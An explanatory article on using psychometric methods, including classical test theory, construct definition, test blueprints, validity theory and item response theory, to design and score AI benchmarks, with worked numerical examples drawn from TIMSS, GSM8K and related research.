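# Using psychometric methods to define and score AI benchmarks

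## What a benchmark score is and what psychometrics offers

Psychometrics is the science of measuring attributes that nobody can observe directly, such as a person's proficiency in mathematics. Much of the field developed around examinations, and the SAT, the GRE and the TOEFL use its methods. AI developers have a similar problem. They want to know how good a model is at mathematics, programming or medicine, but they can observe only its answers to particular questions. Since the mid-2010s, a growing number of researchers have applied psychometric methods to benchmarks, the tests developers use to measure these abilities.

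### Items, answers and the response matrix

A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks and a rule for scoring the answers. Psychometricians call each question or task an item. An item might be a multiple-choice question about anatomy or a bug in real software that the model has to fix. Whoever runs the benchmark gives the items to several models and records their scores in a response matrix, a table with a row for each model and a column for each item. In the invented example below, the items are arithmetic problems ordered from easy on the left to hard on the right, and 1 means a correct answer.

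| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Percentage correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 60% |
| Model B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 60% |
| Model C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 80% |
| Share of models correct | 100% | 67% | 67% | 67% | 33% | |

The last column shows the percentage correct, or accuracy, which is the number of ones in a row divided by the number of items. *Position* (Zhuang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes this kind of averaging as the traditional way to evaluate AI systems. Model C has the highest accuracy, and Models A and B tie.

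The bottom row sums each column, and leaderboard readers rarely see these totals. Item 1 is useless for ranking these three models because all of them got it right. Only Model B solved Item 5, which is odd because it missed two much easier items. B may have a skill that the others lack, or the item may have been in its training data. The answer key may also be wrong, and B may have made the same mistake.

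Real response matrices are bigger and messier. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, gives the dimensions of several dozen. MMLU-Pro, a collection of multiple-choice questions from 14 fields, has 48 models and 12,257 items. In SWE-bench Verified, the items are real software issues, and each of the 134 rows is a model combined with a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and steers its attempts. A good scaffold raises the score, so the percentage reflects the combination rather than the model alone. Some matrices are also incomplete. LiveCodeBench keeps adding programming problems and now has 1,055, but older models were tested on only the first 713 or 880, which leaves about 11% of the cells empty. Two models' percentages on it may therefore come from different sets of items.

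### Constructs, reliability and classical test theory

Five arithmetic problems on a test serve as evidence of a more general attribute that the test's designers want to measure, which psychometricians call the construct. In a statistical model, the construct appears as a latent variable, which analysts cannot observe and instead infer from the pattern of answers. *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) uses driving to show when measuring a construct is useful. A driving test is enough to find out whether a system can drive a car, but measuring spatial reasoning is more useful for predicting how the system will cope with an unfamiliar building, a rotated shape and an engineering drawing, because all of those tasks require it.

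A good test must be both reliable and valid. A test is reliable if the same test taker would get about the same score on another day, on an equivalent set of items, or from another grader. It is valid if it measures what its designers wanted it to measure. A test can be reliable without being valid. For example, if a set of numerical problems is written in long, difficult prose, a model's score may be stable from run to run and still reflect its reading ability as much as its numerical reasoning.

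The oldest formal account of reliability is classical test theory, which Truong, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Measurement Science Roadmap*, trace to work by Edgeworth in 1888 and Spearman in 1904. It starts from a single equation:

X = T + E

Here X is the observed score, T the true score and E the error. "True score" sounds grander than it is. It means the average that a test taker would get over endless repetitions of equivalent tests, if no repetition left any trace on the next. The error is whatever pushed one particular result above or below that average, such as a lucky guess, an unfortunate wording of the prompt or the randomness in a model's output. If errors are unrelated to true scores, the variances of the two simply add up, and reliability is the part of the observed variance that comes from real differences between test takers:

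reliability = Var(T) / Var(X)

Suppose a mixed group of models has a true-score variance of 90 and an error variance of 10 on a benchmark. Reliability is 90/100, or 0.9, which is respectable. Among a few leading models that lie close together on the same benchmark, the true-score variance might be only 10. The error variance is still 10, so reliability drops to 10/20, or 0.5, and half of the variance in these models' scores is noise.

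People who rank models by percentage correct rely on this theory, even if they have never heard of it. Most AI benchmarks just count the correct items, as Wang and colleagues point out, which gives an easy item the same weight as a hard one. Rodriguez, Barrow and colleagues point out in *Evaluation Examples Are Not Equally Informative* that the theory also assumes the error is equally large for every test taker. This is unlikely to hold for most tests. A set of easy items can separate weak models quite finely, but strong models get nearly all of them right, so their order depends on a few slips.

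### What a percentage leaves out

Models A and B in the table both score 60%, but their scores don't show that one solved the easy items and the other mostly the hard ones. Lalor, Wu and Yu (2016), in *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory*, found the same problem in human scores. They scored about a thousand crowd workers in two ways, by number of correct answers and by item response theory (IRT), a family of models that estimates test takers' proficiency along with the properties of the items. Workers with equal totals often got different IRT scores because they had missed different items, and some workers with more correct answers got lower IRT scores than workers with fewer.

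A leaderboard can also show little progress while contestants improve, if its items leave a gap in difficulty. Rodriguez and colleagues imagine a trivia contest between Ken, whose skill is 4, and Burt, whose skill is 2, on a scale where a player has an even chance of answering an item correctly when its difficulty equals his skill. A third of the items have difficulties between 0 and 1, a third between 2 and 3, and the rest between 6 and 7. Ken beats Burt comfortably, but a new challenger cannot reliably beat Ken without a skill above 6. No items have difficulties between 3 and 6, so a challenger whose skill rises from 4 to 6 barely improves his score.

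The columns are ambiguous in a similar way, because the share of systems that get an item right doesn't show which systems they are. In *Making Sense of Item Response Theory in Machine Learning*, Martínez-Plumed, Prudêncio and colleagues note that if only 10% of systems get an item right, those may be the most capable systems in the pool, or they may be scattered over it with no relation to overall accuracy. The item is hard and useful in the first case, but may be little more than noise in the second.

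A percentage correct also has limited precision. If we treat the items as a random draw from a large pool of similar ones, its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the proportion correct and n is the number of items. For three right out of five, the standard error is about 22 percentage points, so the tie between A and B is very weak evidence that they are equally able. For 400 right out of 500, it is 1.8 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 76.5% to 83.5%, yet leaderboards often print such scores to a decimal place. The formula also doesn't cover every source of uncertainty. Zhuang and colleagues ask what explains the 14.3% of the medical benchmark MedQA that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, missed when it scored 85.7%. Some of it may be medical ignorance, some may be momentary lapses that would not recur in a second run, and some may be bad items.

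Many benchmarks also report a human baseline, which is hard to interpret without knowing which humans it describes. Lalor and colleagues took 180 pairs of sentences from a well-known dataset in which the task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They gave the pairs to workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk in two sets of 90, with about a thousand workers for each set. All the workers were in the United States and had approval ratings above 97%, and the researchers excluded anyone who failed the attention checks. They then scored a neural network of the period on the same scale as the workers. On the easier "implies" pairs, the network's accuracy was 96.5%, which put its proficiency score at the 45th percentile of the workers. Its accuracy on the harder "contradicts" pairs was 78.9%, but its proficiency score there was higher than those of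 96% of the workers.

The exact percentiles behind this reversal deserve some caution. The accuracies come from a larger pool of pairs than the percentiles do. Every "implies" pair that survived the statistical screening was also very easy for the average worker, so one or two slips could move a test taker far up or down the ranking. The answer key came from crowd workers' votes, and when a thousand people labelled each pair, 28% of the pairs failed to reach a two-thirds majority for any label. "Human level" on this task meant agreeing with the majority about as often as a typical American crowd worker does, and the same network would have ranked differently against linguists or schoolchildren.

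### From examinations to AI research

Lalor and colleagues believed that they were the first to bring IRT to language processing. They estimated the properties of the items from people's answers, then scored the machine on that human scale. At about the same time, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues used only machines as test takers. They treated each example in a dataset as an item and gave the items to 128 classifiers, which are programs that sort examples into categories. They also added seven artificial classifiers, including one that was always right, one that was always wrong and three that guessed at random. The idea mostly worked, but the results were hard to interpret, especially once the artificial classifiers were included. The longer study that followed, *Item response theory in AI* (Martínez-Plumed, Prudencio and colleagues, 2019), explains what the item properties mean for classification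 and how to use estimated proficiency to compare classifiers. Researchers still have to choose between a human and a machine population, because a proficiency score only has meaning relative to the group whose answers set the scale.

By 2021 public leaderboards had made much larger response matrices possible. Rodriguez and colleagues used one from SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension benchmark, with 161 systems and 11,873 items, or about 1.9 million answers. They ranked the systems on pairs of separate item samples and checked how well the two rankings agreed. Rankings by IRT agreed better than rankings by accuracy. The gain was modest and was greatest for small samples, as one would expect, because a plain average over thousands of items is already stable. Rodriguez and colleagues also noted that the method needs every system's answer to every item, which often only a leaderboard's organisers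 have. *Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory* (2021) applied the same approach across 29 datasets and 18 models. The dataset from which Lalor and colleagues had drawn their sentence pairs five years earlier was among those that no longer seemed to separate strong models.

All of this work improved the scoring of existing benchmarks. Wang and colleagues argued for a more ambitious change, because general-purpose models get requests that no benchmark designer foresaw. They proposed that evaluators start by identifying constructs instead of collecting tasks, then write items for each construct and check that the resulting test is reliable and valid. In their example, an evaluator would measure a medical assistant's communication and clinical reasoning, and could then predict its performance even in forms of practice that do not yet exist. But their main evidence that constructs predict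 later outcomes comes from research on people, where measures such as cognitive ability forecast school grades. They left it to others to test whether the constructs of a language model have the same predictive power.

Wang and colleagues distinguish this programme from another line of research also called psychometrics, in which researchers give language models personality questionnaires written for people and treat the answers as a profile of the model. They think such profiles can mislead. Reversing the order of the questions, which people would hardly notice, can substantially change a model's answers, and nobody has shown that the human traits behind the questionnaire exist in the model. The items in a proficiency test have right and wrong answers, and an evaluator can check whether success on some items goes with success on others, so these tests do not need a theory of the model's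 character.

Zhuang and colleagues, two of whom work at the Educational Testing Service, made a related case at a leading machine-learning conference in 2025, but put more weight on saving computing time. One full run of HELM, a large collection of benchmarks, could take over 4,000 hours on graphics processors, and they argued that a test that picks its items to suit each model could take far fewer. They also wanted scores that people could compare across benchmarks. If a medical system gets 20% on one benchmark and 99% on another, we can't tell from the percentages alone whether the system is good or the second benchmark is easy. Their argument assumes that AI systems behave regularly enough for psychometric models to fit, perhaps because so many share an architecture and much of their training data. They conceded that this assumption needs more testing and that AI may need its own "Machine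 Psychometrics".

In Truong and colleagues' view, psychometricians have a century of theory about what a test measures but comparatively little data, while AI researchers have millions of answers but often no clear account of what their benchmarks are for. Truong and colleagues leave safety evaluation out of their roadmap because, they argue, the right response there depends on context and values, which makes it a different kind of measurement problem. The call for constructs has begun to produce methods. Microsoft's *ADeLe* describes one that characterises tasks and models on the same set of capabilities, such as reasoning and domain knowledge, to predict how a model will do on new tasks. The underlying paper appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. Its author list, as given in Microsoft's *Accelerating Foundation Models Research*, includes Martínez-Plumed and co-authors of both the 2023 and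 the 2025 proposals.

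## Defining what a benchmark is meant to measure

"Mathematics" is too loose a description of a construct, the attribute a test is meant to measure. It covers skills as different as long division, geometric proof and reading a bar chart, and a benchmark author could write a thousand items on any one of them. Before psychometricians write items, they state the construct and its boundaries, name the population of test takers and decide what people will use the scores for. Then they draw up a blueprint, which sets how many items the test will have for each content area, kind of thinking and format. They write the items to fit this blueprint.

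Even "proficiency in grade-school mathematics" can be defined in many ways. A test developer has to ask whether the definition follows a particular curriculum, which school years it covers, and whether proficiency means knowing procedures or also applying them and reasoning with them (Fang, Oberski and Nguyen, 2025, *PATCH! Psychometrics-AssisTed BenCHmarking of Large Language Models against Human Populations*). The answers depend partly on whether the scores will compare students within one school or schools across a country.

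A construct's boundaries are hardest to draw around skills that an item requires but the construct leaves out, such as arithmetic. TIMSS, an international survey of mathematics and science that over 70 countries use, gives eighth-grade students an on-screen calculator. Its item writers aim for problems on which the calculator makes little difference, according to von Davier and Kennedy's *TIMSS 2027 Assessment Frameworks* (2025). The AIME, an American competition exam that AI developers often use as a benchmark, bans calculators, so its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A high score would therefore not predict how well a model handles larger numbers, as Bean, Kearns and colleagues note in *Measuring what Matters* (2025).

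A benchmark author has to define the population of test takers, because an item that distinguishes stronger from weaker thirteen-year-olds may be trivial for every current model. The definition should include whether the models can use tools. The intended use of the scores determines how much evidence the author needs. A tutoring company choosing between two models mainly wants to know which one makes fewer mistakes on its pupils' homework. A researcher who takes the same scores as evidence of "reasoning" has to show that the items require reasoning and that the models had not memorized the answers.

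### From a concept to a measurement

Social scientists have measured vague and disputed concepts such as democracy and ideology for decades. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) borrows a four-level scheme from the political scientists Adcock and Collier: the background concept, the systematised concept, the measurement instrument and the measurements.

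Their main example is a test of how much a chatbot's output demeans social groups. The background concept covers every social group and everything people have meant by "demeaning". To get a systematised concept, the researchers narrow this to an explicit definition. They might choose three groups (women, people over 40 and people with disabilities) and list observable patterns of language, such as comparing a group to an animal or a disease. They also decide how the patterns add up to a score, for instance by summing the number of times each one occurs. The instrument is what they use to do the counting, including the annotators, their written guidelines and the procedure for adding up. The measurements are the numbers that result when the annotators apply it to a sample of outputs.

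Separating the levels makes it easier to see what a disagreement is about. Someone with a disability may object that the list of patterns leaves out calling disabled people "inspirational". That is a fault in the systematised concept, and people can spot it without reading code. An engineer may find that a bug drops one of the counts from the total, which is a fault in the instrument. In practice, researchers go back and forth between the levels, because a definition that seems sound may be impractical to apply.

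Wallach and colleagues think that AI researchers often jump from the background concept straight to the instrument. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used stereotyping benchmarks, gave crowd workers only a general definition of a stereotype. The workers had to decide for themselves whether a true generalisation about a group counts as one, and they may have reached different answers. Mathematics benchmarks have a milder form of the problem. MATH, a set of competition problems, is meant to measure problem-solving ability, while FrontierMath is meant to show what AI might contribute to mathematical research, but people cite both as measures of mathematical reasoning. Wallach and colleagues concede that such benchmarks usually come with a partial definition, but say that developers tend to mix it up with decisions about where to get the problems. Their position paper relies on examples like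 these rather than on an experiment in which better-defined benchmarks predicted more.

### A blueprint with numbers

TIMSS has one of the most detailed public blueprints. For eighth-grade mathematics, von Davier and Kennedy list 20 topics, each worth about 5% of the score points. The content targets are therefore 30% for number (six topics), 30% for algebra (six), 20% for geometry and measurement (four) and 20% for data and probability (four). Separate targets cover cognitive domains, the kinds of thinking that items require, with 35% for knowing (recalling facts and carrying out routine procedures), 40% for applying and 25% for reasoning. Every item belongs to exactly one content domain and one cognitive domain.

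Someone writing a 200-point test on this model could multiply the two sets of targets. Number questions would be worth 30% of the 200 points, or 60, and the number questions that test knowing would be worth 35% of those 60, or 21.

| | Knowing | Applying | Reasoning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 21 | 24 | 15 | 60 |
| Algebra | 21 | 24 | 15 | 60 |
| Geometry and measurement | 14 | 16 | 10 | 40 |
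| Data and probability | 14 | 16 | 10 | 40 |
| Total | 70 | 80 | 50 | 200 |

The published targets fix only the totals, so multiplying them assumes that every content domain should have the same mix of kinds of thinking. An author could reasonably put more of the reasoning into geometry. Each topic gets 10 points. TIMSS also sets about 85% of its items in a context, such as a story about prices or distances, and presents the rest as bare mathematics so that a heavy reading load does not hide what a student can do. At one point per item, that makes 170 items with a context and 30 without.

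Every benchmark has a mix of items like this, whether or not its author chose it, and the proportions affect the score. A model that earns 95% of the knowing points, 90% of the applying points and 60% of the reasoning points would score about 84% on the test above. If the author had collected whatever items were easiest to find and ended up with 70% knowing, 20% applying and 10% reasoning, the same model would score 90.5%.

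The actual test matches its blueprint only approximately. The 2023 round had the same eighth-grade targets, which Philpot, Lindquist and colleagues set out in *TIMSS 2023 Mathematics Framework*. Aldrich, Bookbinder and Khorramdel (2024) report in *Developing the TIMSS Mathematics and Science Achievement Instruments* that the final test had 204 items worth 212 points. All four content domains were within two percentage points of their targets. Knowing accounted for 29% of the points instead of 35%, while applying and reasoning accounted for 44% and 27%. For the imaginary model above, the difference would be less than one point. Items worth 71% of the points required students to construct an answer, for example by typing a number or drawing a graph, and the rest let them select one from a list.

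To fill the blueprint, about 120 representatives from 50 countries attended an online workshop where groups drafted items for topics assigned in advance, including about 300 items for eighth-grade mathematics. The writers followed a manual with rules such as using an invented currency, the "zed", so that nobody had to convert prices. After several reviews, the developers field-tested 163 eighth-grade mathematics items, with about 200 students per country answering each one. They then removed items that were too easy, too hard or poor at separating strong students from weak ones. The final test had 85 new items and 119 from earlier rounds, which TIMSS keeps secret so that it can reuse them to measure trends.

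### Eight steps, six steps and GSM8K

Fang and colleagues compared the usual stages of psychometric test development with those of benchmark building. The table below pairs the stages that correspond most closely.

| Psychometric test | AI benchmark |
|---|---|
| 1. Specify the construct and the need for a test | 1. Specify the need for a test, and sometimes the construct |
| 2. Plan the test | 2. Plan the benchmark |
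| 3. Develop items: refine the construct, write items with experts, review them, pilot them, analyse their statistical quality | 3. Develop a dataset: collect existing items and check their quality, or have people write or annotate items, then check agreement and errors |
| 4. Assemble the test and specify its versions and scoring | 4. Assemble the dataset |
| 5. Give the test to the intended test takers | 5. Choose models and evaluate them |
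| 6. Analyse item quality again and drop bad items from the scoring | No separate step |
| 7. Score the answers and set norms | No separate step |
| 8. Publish a technical manual | 6. Release the benchmark |

Their example of the six-step route is GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems that OpenAI released in 2021. In one problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the solver has to find the total, 72. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues wanted varied problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and they avoided scraping the web because scraping lets in errors. According to *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), contractors hired through Surge AI wrote the problems and other contractors solved them. A problem went into the dataset if the two answers matched. Cobbe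 and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% of the problems had serious errors, set aside 1,000 for testing and evaluated versions of GPT-3.

This procedure is good at catching wrong answers and ambiguous wording. But agreement between contractors on the answers doesn't show whether the problems cover the subject, or which ones separate strong solvers from weak ones.

Fang and colleagues have four complaints. Cobbe and colleagues did not tie the construct to a curriculum or a school year, and the problems leave out areas such as geometry and data. They wrote that a bright middle-school student should be able to solve every problem, but nobody had tried the problems on a representative sample of students. They did not analyse the difficulty and discrimination of the items. They also left out the writers' instructions, the pilot results and the agreement statistics, so outsiders cannot check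 the quality of the work, and Fang and colleagues had to reconstruct some of the process themselves. Fang and colleagues' description of the content as algebra is debatable, because Cobbe and colleagues say that the vast majority of the problems can be solved without defining a variable, so many of them would fall under number rather than algebra in TIMSS.

Cobbe and colleagues made GSM8K to study how different training methods improve with more data, and 7,500 of its 8,500 problems were for training. For that purpose, a large supply of fairly clean problems at a suitable difficulty mattered more than covering a curriculum. That design becomes a problem when people read the scores as a measure of grade-school mathematics, or of reasoning in general.

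### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues checked how common such gaps are. They searched 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, and found 2,189 whose title or abstract mentioned both benchmarks and language models. GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, screened out the clearly irrelevant ones, leaving 522. Twenty-nine experts read these and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each paper, a reviewer answered a fixed list of questions about what the benchmark was supposed to measure, its tasks, its scoring and the claims its authors made.

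Of the papers, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, as with "harmlessness". Only about four in ten papers therefore had a definition that most researchers would accept. In 61.2% of the benchmarks, the construct combined several abilities, which Bean and colleagues would like authors to measure separately.

Benchmark developers often chose items for convenience. Of the benchmarks, 42.6% reused at least some items from earlier benchmarks, and 12.3% relied entirely on data that was easy to get. Only 17.1% drew any items at random from a defined set of possible tasks, though 55.2% at least partly selected items to cover such a set, which is closer to working from a blueprint. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 16.0% reported uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models.

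About half of the papers (53.4%) offered some evidence that the benchmark measured the intended construct. That figure is probably generous, because it includes papers whose authors only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. Fewer papers made comparisons that could provide firmer evidence: 35.2% compared their results with other benchmarks of similar abilities, and 31.2% with a more realistic setting.

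These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently coded a random sample of 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. This only moderate agreement suggests that some of the questions required considerable judgement. Differences of a few percentage points therefore mean little, but coding errors are unlikely to explain why so few papers used statistical tests. The review also doesn't cover benchmarks that companies released outside these conferences, including some that developers cite most, or anything published after 2024.

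From the results, Bean and colleagues drew up a checklist with eight headings. Authors should:

- define what they are measuring
- keep other skills from affecting the score
- choose representative items
- explain the limits of any data they reuse
- prepare for test items leaking into training data
- compare models statistically
- analyse the models' errors
- justify the claim that the benchmark measures its construct

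They suggest using the list early in the design and do not expect every benchmark to satisfy every point. An author can skip a point for good reason and explain why in an appendix.

### Benchmarks that begin with a construct

Educational testers have a more formal way to plan a test, called evidence-centred design, which the TIMSS developers also follow. They treat the test as an argument, which they write before the items. *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (2026) describes the parts of this argument in terms taken from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. Suppose the claim is that a student can solve linear equations. The data are her answers to a set of equations. The warrant, which connects the data to the claim, is that people who can solve such equations usually get these items right. The backing is the theory and research that support the warrant.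 A rebuttal is another explanation for the same answers, such as guessing. For an AI model, the obvious rebuttal is that it saw the items in training.

Evidence-centered design has five layers. Designers analyse the subject, then state the claims they want to make and the evidence each would need. They then specify which features of an answer count as evidence and how to score them, build the tasks, and administer the test. *ECBD* (Liu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) adapts this method for language-processing benchmarks. It has five modules, and designers must describe, justify and support their choices in each. The researchers used it to analyse existing benchmarks and found recurring weaknesses in design and documentation that could undermine the scores.

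Teaching is a good test of this approach because much of a teacher's skill is hard to put into an exam question. *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for second-language education, first reviewed AI benchmarks in medicine and other high-stakes fields and concluded that recalling facts was too narrow a target. It then used established teaching frameworks and an analysis of the tasks language educators do at work to define competent teaching as a taxonomy of competencies. This taxonomy guided the benchmark and gave applied judgement a central place.

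In *Measuring the Professional Educational Competence of Foundation Models*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started from a construct that examining bodies had already defined. Their benchmark, EDU 1.0, has 10,012 items from teacher-entry exams, including the Praxis tests and China's national exams. They organised it around three competencies that the exams share: basic literacy and knowledge, principles of teaching, and expertise in teaching a particular subject. Besides written questions, it includes interview and demonstration tasks.

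Basing a benchmark on existing exams saves years of work and makes the standard easy for outsiders to recognise, but the benchmark also inherits the exams' assumptions. A person who passes can usually do many ordinary things that the exam doesn't test, such as noticing that a child has stopped listening, but a model that passes may not be able to. Li and colleagues treat the exams as a proxy for competence and say that the scores do not establish that a model is ready for use. *Automated Benchmark Generation from Domain Guidelines Informed by Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026) also finds exam-based measures of teaching limited in scope, because teaching depends so much on practice and context. L2-Bench is closer to everyday teaching, but its developers had to make more of their own judgements about what matters.

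Several other AI benchmarks use only the cognitive side of a blueprint, sorting items by Bloom's taxonomy. This 1956 scheme runs from recalling facts to more demanding skills such as analysis, and corresponds roughly to the three kinds of thinking in TIMSS. On one of these benchmarks, BloomAPR, AI systems for repairing programs did well at memorisation but struggled with higher levels of reasoning, a difference that a single percentage would have hidden.

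### Three accounts of validity

A blueprint can show that a test covers what its author intended. Validity concerns whether the scores measure the construct, and theorists disagree about what validity requires.

In 1955 the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl argued that a construct gets its meaning from a network of relations to test scores, other constructs and the outcomes it should predict. On this view, anyone who builds a mathematics benchmark has to commit to predictions. For example, models that do well on GSM8K should also do well on MATH, and GSM8K scores should be less closely related to scores on common-sense questions. If the predictions fail, either the test or the theory needs changing.

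Even when a theory predicts results correctly, a rival theory may predict them equally well. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, another chapter of its textbook, gives the example of four items with correlated scores, two for each of two abilities. The abilities may be related, or one general ability may contribute to all four items alongside more specific skills. For suitable parameters, both models imply exactly the same correlations, so more answers to the same items would not show which model is right.

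Samuel Messick defined validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of a test's scores, rather than as a property of the test itself. Michael Kane later described how to lay out that support as a chain of inferences. A benchmark author therefore has to say what the score is supposed to show and provide evidence for that claim. The evidence may come from expert reviews of the content, comparisons with other measures or results in new settings. Messick also included the consequences of using the scores as part of validity, which is more controversial. If developers start training for a safety benchmark because regulators rely on it, the scores may rise while the risks stay the same.

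A benchmark can be good for one purpose and poor for another. Bean and colleagues judged GSM8K "generally valid" for measuring performance on grade-school mathematics questions, although they thought leaked items had probably raised scores over time. They were less satisfied with its use as evidence of logical reasoning. Fang and colleagues judged it more harshly because they assessed it against a stronger claim, that it measures proficiency across grade-school mathematics and allows comparisons with students.

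Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, warns that sound evidence for each step of an argument can still fail to support the conclusion. One study may test a bare model on legal questions, and another may test lawyers who review drafts from a different system. Even if both are well done, together they do not show that the first model will work well in a law firm. Reynolds also responds to the philosopher Timo Freiesleben, who argues that this style of argument cannot explain what a word like "reasoning" means and that capability benchmarks need the kind of network Cronbach and Meehl proposed. Reynolds replies that people can check whether a result carries over to new cases without first settling what reasoning is. That seems right for a firm deciding whether to buy a product, but it does not help an author who wants to put "reasoning" in a benchmark's name.

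Denny Borsboom's account of validity is the hardest to satisfy. He considers a test valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Suppose a coding benchmark takes its items from a popular tutorial site, and the top models are those that trained on the site. Memorisation then causes the differences between the scores, so the benchmark is not a valid measure of coding ability. A benchmark can also fail the first condition, that the attribute exists. If "reasoning" is only a label for a collection of separate skills, no benchmark can measure it as a single attribute, however carefully its author writes the blueprint.

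The Stanford chapter combines the accounts, using Borsboom's conditions to define validity and Messick's gathering of evidence to establish it in practice. It also notes that AI researchers have an advantage over psychologists because they can change a model's training and see how its scores change. Clean experiments of this kind are still rare. If extra training on proofs raises a model's GSM8K score, the model may reason better, or it may only have become used to the format of the problems. To tell the difference, researchers would need a comparison model trained on the format alone.

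## How item response theory turns answers into a proficiency score

Item response theory (IRT) gives every item a curve that shows the probability of a correct answer at each level of proficiency. Livingston (2020), in *Basic Concepts of Item Response Theory*, interprets a probability of 0.70 to mean that 70% of test takers at that proficiency level would answer the item correctly. Once the curves are available, scoring means finding the proficiency that best explains a test taker's answers.

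### The item curves

The simplest curve comes from the one-parameter logistic model. It is also called the Rasch model, after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, who published it in 1960:

P(θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

P(θ) is the probability that a test taker with proficiency θ (theta) answers the item correctly, b is the item's difficulty, and exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The probability depends only on the gap between θ and b. It is 50% when proficiency equals difficulty, 73% when proficiency is one unit higher, and 27% when it is one unit lower. The graph of P(θ) is S-shaped, and changing b slides it left or right without altering its shape. Difficulty is therefore a position on the proficiency scale, which Baker (2001) calls a "location index" in *The Basics of Item Response Theory*.

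The two-parameter model adds the discrimination a, which sets how steep the curve is:

P(θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

If an item's discrimination parameter, a, is 0.5, a test taker one unit below the item's difficulty has a 38% chance of answering correctly and a test taker one unit above it has a 62% chance, so the item hardly distinguishes between them. If a is 2, their chances are 12% and 88%.

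On a multiple-choice item, even a hopeless test taker sometimes picks the right option. The three-parameter model allows for this with a guessing parameter c:

P(θ) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The curve now starts at c instead of zero. Truong and Koyejo (2025) note in *AI Measurement Science* that one might expect c to be about 0.25 with four options. Tempting wrong options can push it lower. The meaning of b also changes slightly. Without guessing, b is the proficiency at which a test taker has a 50% chance of answering correctly, which is how Taschetto and Fileto define difficulty in *Evaluating Large Language Models through Multidimensional Item Response Theory*. When c is 0.25, the chance at θ = b is 62.5%, halfway between 25% and 100%. A four-parameter model also lowers the top of the curve, for items that even strong test takers sometimes miss.

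Some versions of these formulas multiply a by 1.7. Fang and colleagues include this constant, which keeps the values of a comparable with those from an older model that used the normal distribution. TIMSS's *Achievement Scaling Methodology* (2024) omits it from the two-parameter model. Both versions can describe the same curves, but with different values of a, so anyone who borrows published item parameters has to know which version produced them. For an item with a = 1 and b = 0, a test taker at θ = 1 has an 85% chance of answering correctly with the constant and a 73% chance without it. The calculations below leave it out.

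### Partial credit

Some items are worth more than one point. For these, TIMSS's *Scale Anchoring to Interpret Achievement Results* (2024) uses the generalised partial credit model, alongside the two- and three-parameter models for one-point items. If the possible scores run from 0 to m, the probability of scoring k is:

P(score = k) = exp(Sₖ) / (exp(S₀) + exp(S₁) + … + exp(Sₘ))

where S₀ = 0 and Sₖ = a(θ − b + d₁) + … + a(θ − b + dₖ)

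As before, a is the item's discrimination, and b is its overall location. Each threshold parameter d shifts one step, such as the step from one point to two, and an item's d values add up to zero. Muraki built the model in *A Generalized Partial Credit Model* by applying the two-parameter curve to each pair of neighbouring scores. The probability curves for k − 1 points and k points cross where θ = b − dₖ.

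For a two-point item with a = 1, b = 0, d₁ = 0.5 and d₂ = −0.5, the crossings are at −0.5 and 0.5. A test taker at θ = 0.5 has S₁ = 1 and S₂ = 1, so the probabilities of scoring zero, one and two points are about 16%, 42% and 42%. One and two points are equally likely because θ is at the second crossing. The steps do not have to be in order of difficulty. If the second is easier than the first, one point is never the most likely score, because most test takers who manage the first step also manage the second.

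### Estimating proficiency from five answers

Suppose we already know the parameters of five items, and two models take the test. Each gets three items right, so both score 60%.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty (b) | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Discrimination (a) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Model B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

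Under the two-parameter model, a test taker at θ = 0 has chances of 0.62, 0.56, 0.50, 0.32 and 0.12 on the five items. To get the probability of Model A's answers, we multiply the chances of success on the first three by the chances of failure on the last two: 0.62 × 0.56 × 0.50 × 0.68 × 0.88, or about 0.105. The same calculation gives 0.058 at θ = 1 and 0.052 at θ = −1, so a proficiency near 0 explains A's answers better than either of those. In general:

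L(θ) = the product over all items of Pᵢ(θ) if the answer is right, or 1 − Pᵢ(θ) if it is wrong

L is the likelihood, and the value of θ at its peak is the maximum-likelihood estimate. For the two-parameter model, taking the logarithm of L and setting its slope to zero leads to a simple condition:

Σ aᵢuᵢ = Σ aᵢPᵢ(θ)

The symbol Σ means a sum over the items, and uᵢ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The left side is the test taker's score, with each right answer weighted by its item's discrimination. The right side is the weighted score we would expect from someone with proficiency θ. The estimate is the θ that makes the two sides equal.

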